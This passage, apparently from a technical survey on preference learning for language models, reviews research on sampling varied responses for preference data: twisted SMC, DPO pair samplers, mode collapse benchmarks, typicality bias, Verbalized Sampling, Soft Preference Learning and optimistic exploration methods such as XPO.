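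The difficulty is to weight an opening before its ending exists. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network, the twist function ψ, for this. The ideal twist is the average final weight over all the ways the policy might continue. If an opening leads to a final weight of 20 in one case out of ten and to 1 otherwise, its ideal twist is 2.9. When the policy supplies the next token, each step's weight is

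ψ(opening with the new token) / ψ(opening before it).

The last step uses the true weight w(y) instead of the twist, so the estimate of Z is correct on average even if the twists are inaccurate. Inaccurate twists still make the search less efficient.

The twists can also directly guide which tokens are chosen. The program multiplies the policy's probability for each next token by that token's twist and rescales, which is the same as adding log ψ to the token's logit. This change depends on what text is likely to follow each token, unlike a rise in temperature.

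Zhao and colleagues train the twists with a contrastive update, which raises ψ on openings taken from target samples and lowers it on openings to which the current twists give too much weight. When no exact target samples are available, the program approximates them by weighting its own samples with w, which again requires it to have found some samples that are likely under the target.

Their first test tried to sample toxic stories from a small model of children's stories, as a way of finding rare bad behaviour before users do. The weight was 1 if a classifier was more than 99% sure that the story was toxic and 0 otherwise. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of samples to find such a story, and plain importance sampling from the policy generally found none. With learned twists, sequential Monte Carlo eventually sampled the target almost exactly, and using the twists to choose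 tokens cut the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude. When the twists were used this way, copying promising openings made no further difference.

Zhao and colleagues then compared single samples from several trained methods. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm usual in RLHF. Distributional policy gradient, or DPG, trains a policy to cover the target. In the toxicity and sentiment tests, the weight was now a classifier's probability for a toxic story or a one-star review. Infilling meant writing 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token ending. Each cell gives the KL divergence of the method from the target, followed by that of the target from the method:

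| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

For exploration, the number after the slash matters more, because it is high when a method seldom produces responses that the target contains. On toxic stories, PPO does best of the three by the other measure but worst by this one, which fits its tendency to settle on part of the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule uses this same divergence, and for infilling it estimates roughly 130 draws per target from DPG and over a million from PPO.

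These tests used small models, a 33-million-parameter model for stories and GPT-2 Medium for reviews. Sequential Monte Carlo also has a drawback for preference data that the tests don't measure. It copies partial responses, so two responses from one run may share an opening and be nearly identical. A developer who wants a varied pair could take each response from a separate run, which would double the compute.

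### Whole responses and single tokens

Applying a weight at each token can give a different result from applying it to the whole response. Suppose a response begins with A (60%) or B (40%). After A there are ten equally likely continuations, and after B there is only one. At temperature 2, the program takes the square root of each token's probability and rescales, so A's share falls to 55%. Applying the square root to whole responses instead raises A's share to 79%. Each of the ten A responses has a probability of 6%, whose square root is 0.245, so together they add up to 2.45. The single B response has a probability of 40%, whose square root is 0.63.

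As with truncation rules, the difference arises because rescaling at each token ignores how many complete responses can follow that token. If a group of N equally likely responses has total probability P, flattening whole responses in this way gives the group a share proportional to √(PN).

This formula also shows why rarity alone is a poor weight, since it favours groups with many members and gibberish is the largest group. Suppose 1,000 sensible responses share 99% of the probability and a trillion meaningless ones share the remaining 1%. After flattening, the meaningless ones have more than 99.9%. A weight meant to find unusual ideas would have to depend on the rarity of the idea rather than its exact wording, and computing that requires a way to recognise when two responses express the same idea.

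Sharpening has the opposite effect in the same example. Token-level sampling at temperature 0.5 squares each token's probability and chooses A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives B an 82% chance, because no single A response is nearly as likely as B's. Power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025 to improve models' reasoning without further training, sharpens whole responses this way. It avoids openings that are likely only because they have many individually unlikely continuations. But it concentrates probability on responses that were already likely, so it isn't an exploration method in itself.

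Tan and colleagues sample responses from the token-level distribution, then accept or reject them to match a whole-response target. The acceptance step is the same kind used in Gibbs with Gradients, but each proposal is a complete new response. In the flattening example, the program always accepts a move from a B response to an A response but accepts the reverse move only 32% of the time. With enough repetitions, this raises A's share from 55% to 79%. However, each rejection repeats the current response, and a pair of identical responses is useless to raters. The acceptance rate also falls when the token-level distribution is far from the target.

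### Reweighted pairs for preference training

Two papers apply reweighting to the choice of response pairs for labelling. Both use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rearranging the reward-weighted target gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z,

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy before preference training. Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Any policy π therefore has an implied reward, r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and DPO adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict the raters' choices.

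The strength of each adjustment depends on the difference between the true and predicted chances of winning. If the true reward gap is 1 and the implied gap is 0, the true and predicted chances are 73% and 50%. If the gaps are 4 and 3, they are 98.2% and 95.3%. The implied gap is wrong by 1 in both cases, but the adjustment is about eight times weaker in the second, where the comparison is more lopsided. The adjustment is scaled by approximately p(1 − p), which also appeared in the Fisher information of a comparison.

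A sampler can correct for this by supplying more lopsided pairs. If Δ is the implied gap between the two responses, it should draw pairs in proportion to

1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ).

The 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs. Since Δ = r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂), each exponential splits into a factor for one response and a factor for the other. The sampler can therefore draw one response with weight exp(r̂), which favors what the policy has learned to prefer, and the other with weight exp(−r̂), which favors what it has learned to avoid.

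This does not make lopsided comparisons more informative than even ones. It gives equal errors in the implied reward equal influence on training.

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove how much this correction helps in a simplified setting, where there are only a few possible responses, each has its own adjustable score, and training uses exact averages. With uniformly chosen pairs, the largest error in an implied reward gap after T updates is at most 0.588ᵀ. With the mixture of ordinary and contrasting pairs, it is at most 0.611 to the power 2ᵀ − 1. After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. When updates are noisy, the mixture is guaranteed to converge only at a slower rate, and to an error proportional to the noise. In simulations with 20 responses, the mixture still had an advantage under noise, but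 a smaller one.

For real text, Shi and colleagues mix logits. If h and h_ref are the logits of the policy and the reference model, the contrasting responses come from

1.5h − 0.5h_ref and 0.5h + 0.5h_ref.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF* (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback), use the same idea with smaller coefficients:

(1 + β)h − βh_ref and (1 − β)h + βh_ref.

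Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the policy gives the first a probability of 80% while the reference model gives it 50%. The formulas of Shi and colleagues give this token 89% in one response and 67% in the other. PILAF with β = 0.1 gives it 82% and 78%. PILAF's difference at each token is small, but it can add up over a long response.

Mixing logits applies the weights token by token, so neither method draws exactly from the whole-response distributions in the theory. PILAF also approximates the share of contrasting pairs. The exact share depends on two normalisers that take too much computation to calculate, so Feng and colleagues set both to 1, which makes half the pairs contrasting. The product of these normalisers is at least 1, so the exact rule would use contrasting pairs at least half the time, and more often when the implied reward varies widely.

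### What the pair samplers achieved

Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model in place of human raters. They compared PILAF with three other ways of choosing a pair of responses: drawing both from the current policy, taking the best and worst of eight by implied reward, and drawing one from the policy and one from the reference model. They used an iterative setting, where the program collected a large batch of labels and then trained on it, and an online setting, where it collected new labels at every training step.

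| Method | Reward, iterative | KL, iterative | Reward, online | KL, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a reduction of around 40% in labels and computation. In the online setting, it barely beat ordinary sampling on reward but stayed closer to the reference model. PILAF also recovered better when training started from a policy that had overfitted an older dataset. Generating a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because contrasting responses require running both models at every token. Best-of-eight takes four times as much.

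Shi and colleagues trained two smaller models for three rounds on 10,000 prompts each. The numbers are win rates against the reference model on test prompts, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed logits | 80.7% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline gain of 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF is over pairs from the reference model. Over pairs from the current policy, a stronger baseline, the gain is 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where the results of mixed logits varied by 1.7 between runs. The Iterative-Prompt run also used only contrasting pairs, although the simulations suggested that these have no stable advantage without ordinary pairs. Each label was the exact probability that one response would win, which contains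 more information than a person's single choice.

In both papers, the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the results, so the experiments don't show whether people would prefer the trained policies. Neither paper reports how varied the responses were, so the gains could come from better use of each comparison, without the policies producing any new kind of text.

The formulas also limit how much these samplers can explore. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so mixing their logits changes nothing. Feng and colleagues therefore had to begin their comparison in the second iteration. Later, the weights amplify differences that training has already produced, but these differences may be unrelated to a good answer the policy has never generated. Methods that add an optimism bonus try to address this limit directly.

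Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their theory neglects exploration, because it assumes a set of responses small enough to sample uniformly. They suggest a possible solution for cases where the reward is linear in a limited number of features. A small set of responses whose features span every dimension would then be enough to learn the best policy, so a program wouldn't have to search every possible text. It would still have to generate responses that differ in each dimension.

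## Why do tuned models repeat themselves, and what makes their answers vary?

Every sampler described so far starts from what the policy already produces, and models tuned on preferences produce little variety. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for the best car to get in 2023. All five answers they published recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight people asked the same question named eight different cars. If a developer sends two such samples from the model to a rater, both will probably recommend the same car.

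### How strong mode collapse is

NoveltyBench contains 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues wrote 100 of them, such as a request for a riddle, and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1. A classifier grouped the answers, treating two as the same if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. A story retold with new character names therefore counts as a repeat.

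| Model | Distinct answers out of ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The utility score combines variety with quality. Repeats add nothing, later answers count for less, and the maximum is ten. Larger models often varied less than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, but its low utility suggests many of them were poor. The counts are approximate because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of test pairs, though the paper's appendix gives 71%.

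Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also compared models with one another. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and converted the answers into embeddings. They computed the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

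These numbers make the collapse look stronger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary, so they measured the similarity between answers that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues now describe their random pairs as a guide to the scale of the measure, not a matched baseline.

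Counting ideas avoids this problem. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Some answers listed several metaphors. Among those that settled on one, 85% used a river, so two drawn at random from that group would both use it about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, and people have also long compared it to a river. Neither paper has a human baseline, so these results don't show how much less varied the models are than people.

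Newer models also repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues used a pool of models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity within a model of 0.805, consistent with the earlier result.

### How training amplifies small differences in reward

With a KL penalty of strength β, RLHF aims for the reward-weighted target from the previous section, where ρ is the original model:

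π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Suppose the original model gives answers A and B the same probability, and A's reward is higher by g. The optimal policy then chooses A over B with probability σ(g/β), whereas raters prefer A with probability σ(g). Training therefore divides the reward gap by β, which makes it much larger when β is small. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

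| Reward gap | Raters who prefer A | Policy's share for A, β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, only about one pair of samples in 75 contains both answers, although 38% of raters prefer B. In a more extreme example from Slocum and colleagues, 80% of raters prefer A, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces A 99.9999% of the time. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which has to keep the policy close to the original model and also keep its answers varied, so a small β weakens both effects.

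This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice it often stops earlier, so real policies may be less extreme.

The gap may also be an error in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with the scores from six reward models. The agreement was weaker among answers that people rated about equally. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when the answers vary less in quality. But if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training amplifies that difference as it would a real preference.

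### A preference for typical text

Raters may also like familiar wording for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it as

r(y) = r_true(y) + κ log ρ(y),

where κ is the strength of the bias and log ρ(y) measures how typical the text is under the original model. Substituting this into the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + κ/β.

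If two answers are equally good and the original model gives them 60% and 40%, setting κ = β makes γ = 2 and raises the first answer's share to 69%. Setting κ = 5β makes γ = 6 and raises it to 92%. Tuning therefore favors the more typical of equally good answers, even if the reward model predicts the raters perfectly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated κ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

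The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence about its size. The estimates use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a 100-token response, an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to a κ of about 0.0057, which makes γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1. The responses also matched only on correctness, so typical text may have scored better partly because it was clearer.

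Neither explanation covers losses that occur before preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model, as 100% minus their average similarity. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. More than two thirds of the loss therefore came before preference training, though some of the base model's variety may have been text that ignored the instructions. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that a study by Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual test, all the answers fell into one cluster of meaning.

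The training examples themselves can be repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The causes may differ between models, so changing the preference objective may not restore all the lost variety.

### Asking for several answers at once

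A tuned model can often describe a range of answers but doesn't produce that range when asked for one answer at a time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answered opinion questions in the role of a given person. For 57 of 100 pairs of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts.

Verbalized Sampling, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, uses the model's ability to describe a distribution of responses. The prompt asks for five responses, each with a probability, sampled at random from the full distribution. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10. If a collapsed model always gives the most typical reply, it will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but its most typical reply to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a varied list.

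They tested ten models on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. Variety was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Human raters also judged the variety of pairs of responses on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
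| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from requesting a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

An AI judge rated the quality of poems from the basic method about the same as those from the alternatives. Asking for lists and probabilities reduced quality somewhat in smaller models, while having larger models reason first improved both quality and variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on two models. Verbalized Sampling balanced quality and variety better than direct requests or plain lists did, and combining it with a higher temperature helped further.

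With Tulu 3 after DPO, the method raised the variety score from 10.8% to about 30%, which means the average similarity between answers fell from 0.89 to about 0.70. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same embedding model and found about that level of similarity between answers with different ideas. Their prompts were different, so the match is only suggestive, but it makes it less likely that the method changed only the wording.

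Simply asking for many answers may work as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts on simple questions with a known set of valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, asking for all answers covered 92.8% of the set, versus 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. These were enumeration tasks, so the result may not apply to essays or advice.

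Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether the extra variety helps other models learn. They generated 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method and used them to train three smaller models. Average accuracy on three tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, 34.3% with problems from lists, and 36.1% with problems from Verbalized Sampling. Variety was therefore useful in training data, but nobody judged which problems they preferred. The main experiments on this method are also about better output, so a developer who wants preference data would have to test separately whether variety makes raters' choices more informative.

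### Rewording the request

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried describing the model as a producer of unique answers in the system prompt, an instruction that applies to the whole conversation. They also tried paraphrasing the request for each sample. Both methods barely increased the number of distinct answers. Variety improved much more when they asked for a different answer each time and kept all the earlier ones in the conversation. With eight answers per prompt, three models then roughly matched the variety of eight people, all researchers at one institution.

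Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt. The strongest described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It spread the embeddings across more directions, raising a measure of this from 13.8 to 44.8. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, but that model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, which makes the comparison less certain.

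### Giving variety its own weight in training

Soft Preference Learning, proposed by Slocum and colleagues, separates the two jobs of the KL penalty. It maximises

E[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E[log ρ(y)],

where H(π) is again the policy's entropy. The weight α encourages variety, and β encourages text that is plausible under the original model. Standard RLHF is the special case α = β. The optimal policy is now

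π*(y) ∝ ρ(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α).

Suppose again that 80% of raters prefer A to B and the original model gives both the same probability. The policy's odds in favour of A are then 4 to the power 1/α. With α = 0.1, the policy chooses A 99.9999% of the time, as before. With α = 0.2 it chooses A 99.9% of the time, with α = 0.5 it does so 94% of the time, and with α = 1 it does so 80% of the time, as the raters do.

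A developer can use the same formula to cancel typicality bias. If raters have a bias of strength κ, the exponent of ρ becomes (β + κ)/α. Setting α = β + κ returns the exponent to 1 and removes the extra sharpening, but this requires an estimate of κ for whole responses.

Slocum and colleagues describe α/β as a temperature for whole responses, because the optimal policy raises each response's probability under standard training to the power β/α, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Unlike token-level temperature, this temperature never changes the ranking of complete responses. Flattening the distribution over whole responses can make meaningless strings too common, so the reward and the plausibility term must keep them rare.

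Slocum and colleagues compared Soft Preference Learning with raising the token temperature, using Mistral 7B trained for about 5,000 steps on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They generated 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. With standard DPO, the doctor often had the same name, gender and relationship to the patient. Raising the temperature to 1.4 varied these details but also produced many non-words, and one sample story broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning with α/β = 2 gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage to the text. They also report that it gave better results on hard mathematics problems when the model had several attempts.

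Quality still fell when α was too high. In the training dataset, raters disagree about 37% of the time, and much of this may be noise. Reproducing their split exactly would also reproduce their mistakes, so it helps to amplify the majority view somewhat. The best results came from values between standard training and α = 1.

### Choosing rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the DPO objective but changes the training pairs. It samples several responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model and divides them at a threshold. It then picks the most unusual response above the threshold as the winner and the least unusual one below it as the loser.

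Suppose the model has written four metaphors about time, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Response | Reward | How common | Usual pair | Diverse Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished river metaphor | 0.9 | Common | Winner | |
| Thief metaphor | 0.7 | Rare | | Winner |
| Clumsy river metaphor | 0.3 | Common | | Loser |
| Garbled text | 0.1 | Rare | Loser | |

If a developer pairs the best response with the worst, training favours the river metaphor and discourages rare text. Diverse Preference Optimization instead favours the thief metaphor and discourages a river metaphor. The reward gap in its pair is smaller, so it pushes the model less strongly towards quality. It also doesn't discourage the garbled text, because that response is rare.

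The method depends on the threshold and on a reward model that scores unusual answers fairly. If the thief metaphor had scored 0.4, it could not have won. The method also needs rare answers to be in the sample already. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that DPO gets no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the comparisons.

Other training methods let developers control variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to respond differently to special tokens, each standing for a mode of answering. A developer could then request each mode in turn to build a set of candidates. *PRISM* (2026) trains for controllable variety so that the model produces a wider range of solutions to mathematics and programming problems during later reinforcement learning.

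Like Soft Preference Learning, these methods could give raters better candidates, but their main purpose is to improve the model's output. Testing that output can't show whether a reward model would learn more from the candidates.

### Preferences that independent samples miss

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on preference data. It begins with the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, no number of comparisons between its samples will reveal this difference.

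They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how common such differences are. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose a favourite from four replies to each. Most prompts concerned two contrasts known from international surveys of values: secular and rational values versus traditional ones, and self-expression versus economic and physical security, which researchers call survival values.

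In every country, participants' choices spread across all four combinations of values. The English replies of 21 language models almost all combined secular values with self-expression, and they covered only 41% of the participants' positions. Tests at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1 found no consistent link between temperature and the range of values expressed.

Raters often choose among four replies, so Zhang, Milli and colleagues checked which values sets of four replies expressed. When they sampled the replies independently, only 15% of sets had at least one reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% had one that expressed survival values. When they had the model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," the shares rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

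They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Extra independent samples could not easily match the gain. If every prompt had the same chance of a traditional reply, 15% coverage with four samples would imply a chance of about 4% per sample, and independent sampling would need about 23 replies to reach 60%. It would need even more if the chance were close to zero for some prompts.

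The next experiment tested whether models can learn from the resulting comparisons. It used the prompts from an existing preference dataset, also called PRISM, with three sets of candidates: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, negatively correlated replies from the same model, and the dataset's original replies from 21 models. A GPT-4o judge labelled the comparisons according to one chosen value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues then trained models on them and measured how often the new replies expressed that value better than the old ones.

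With independent samples, the trained models won only slightly more often than chance, and using 21 models didn't solve the problem. With negatively correlated replies, fine-tuning raised the win rate to around 70 to 90%. The gain also appeared for secular values and self-expression, which the models already favoured.

The labels came from an AI judge that applied a single criterion, and the same judge scored the results. When people choose a reply, they also consider accuracy, length and tone, so their choices would provide a weaker signal about values. The experiment shows that the new candidates contained the missing information and that training could use it, but not how many human labels a developer would save.

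Pooling 21 models gave a poor result on values, where the models share a bias, but a pool might still add variety in other respects. The lowest similarity between models that Jiang and colleagues measured was 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. Developers would have to check whether their models differ in the respect they want to learn about.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated replies and one ordinary reply. In the experiments, the researchers instructed the model to represent diverse values, which suits a developer who already suspects that people disagree about values. This instruction is less likely to make the model vary a quality that the developer hasn't thought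 to mention.

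## Can a bonus for novelty or optimism lead a model to new text?

Training can also encourage variety without specifying which qualities should vary. For example, an exploration bonus gives extra reward to responses that the policy has rarely produced or whose quality is still uncertain. Optimistic bonuses treat an uncertain response as good until labels show otherwise. Novelty bonuses reward responses for being unfamiliar and rely on the ordinary reward to keep the text useful.

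### Why sampling from the current policy can fail

In each round of online DPO, the policy writes two responses, a rater picks one, and DPO updates the policy on all the comparisons so far. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this procedure can fail even when only two responses are possible. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a reference model that can keep the policy at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

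The loop fails because the better response has so little probability under the reference model that the policy may never sample it. The response would still be worth finding. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has a KL penalty of β log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million response at β = 0.01, the penalty is 0.14, which a reward gain of 1 would easily outweigh.

### How XPO adds optimism

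Xie and colleagues' method, exploratory preference optimisation or XPO, changes one line of DPO. DPO's formula for the implied reward can be rearranged to

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + (f(y) − V)/β.

Here f is a reward function for which π would be the best policy, and V = β log Z is the penalised reward that π would then achieve. Averaged over responses ỹ from the reference model, log π(ỹ) falls as V rises above the average of f(ỹ). XPO uses this by minimising

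DPO loss + α Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ),

where the ỹᵢ are responses already drawn from the reference model and α sets the strength of the bonus. Among policies that explain the labels about equally well, XPO therefore favours the one whose implied rewards leave the most room to improve on the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, with β = 1. A's reward is 0, and B has no labels yet.

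| Assumed reward of B | Policy's share for B | V | Average reward of reference responses | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.6% | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 69% | 1.07 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

The added term favours the last row, so the policy produces B more often. If B is good, the policy has already improved. If not, the new labels correct the optimistic guess.

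For text, the term gives little direction. On average, minimising it is the same as increasing the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. This takes probability away from typical responses without specifying which others should get it, so moving that probability to gibberish would work just as well as moving it to a new idea. The direction has to come from the comparisons and how the network generalises from them.

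### What the guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues prove that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

(V_max + R_max) exp(2R_max) √(C log(|Π|T/δ) log²T / T).

R_max is the range of possible rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies the network can represent. The result assumes that one of these policies is optimal, that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that every policy gives each response a log-probability within V_max/β of the reference model's.

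C measures coverage by the single distribution that best covers all the policies in Π, rather than by the reference model. It is the largest factor by which any policy in Π makes any response more likely than that distribution does. With two responses, splitting the probability evenly between them gives C ≤ 2, however little probability the reference model gives the better one. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that makes online DPO fail.

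For real text, C could be enormous. If the network could learn to give any chosen response with certainty, C would equal the number of possible responses, which is about 10⁹⁴ for responses of 20 tokens. C is smaller only if the policies overlap.

The guarantee also covers only the number of labels needed, not the amount of computation. It assumes that the program finds the exact minimum of the XPO objective in every round. Xie and colleagues note that the added term makes this objective non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. They expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

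In an earlier version of *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) also ran a small experiment, training an 8B Llama 3 model on three large batches of comparisons labeled by another model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a baseline.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
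| DPO without the bonus | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO with best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO leads plain DPO by about two points on the two chat tests, but it trailed after the first batch. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three to four points between runs with different random seeds, so the lead may be due to chance. Selecting the best and worst of eight responses did better on two of the three tests, but it required generating four times as many responses.

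### Why a wide range of rewards causes trouble

The factor exp(2R_max) in the XPO bound comes from comparisons that one response almost always wins. Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 8 and 6, and the learner compares each with a response C, whose reward is 0. A wins 99.97% of the time and B wins 99.75%. The learner needs about 2,500 comparisons of each with C before the difference between these rates reaches twice its standard error. If C's reward were 6 instead, A would win 88% of the time and B 50%, and about ten comparisons of each would be enough.

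Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, express this as

error in reward ≈ error in win probability / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the chance of winning. When the reward gap is large, p(1 − p) is close to exp(−gap), so a tiny error in the win probability can hide a large error in the reward. XPO is vulnerable because it takes one response in each pair from the reference model. As the policy improves, it wins nearly every time and the labels no longer show how to improve it further.

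Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, replaces the bonus for high reward with a bonus for winning. It adds to the DPO objective

α × the average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)),

where r̂ is the policy's implied reward, y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed rival. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a guess that y is 20 points better than its rival earns hardly more than a guess of 5 points, which already implies a 99.3% chance of winning.

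SE-POPO also replaces the rival in stages. The first rival is the reference model, and the policy trains until it beats that rival almost as often as the best policy would. If the policy wins 95% of the time against a rival with reward 0, its reward is about 3. The trained policy then becomes the next rival, and the process repeats. After roughly R_max stages, the rival is good enough to make the remaining comparisons informative.

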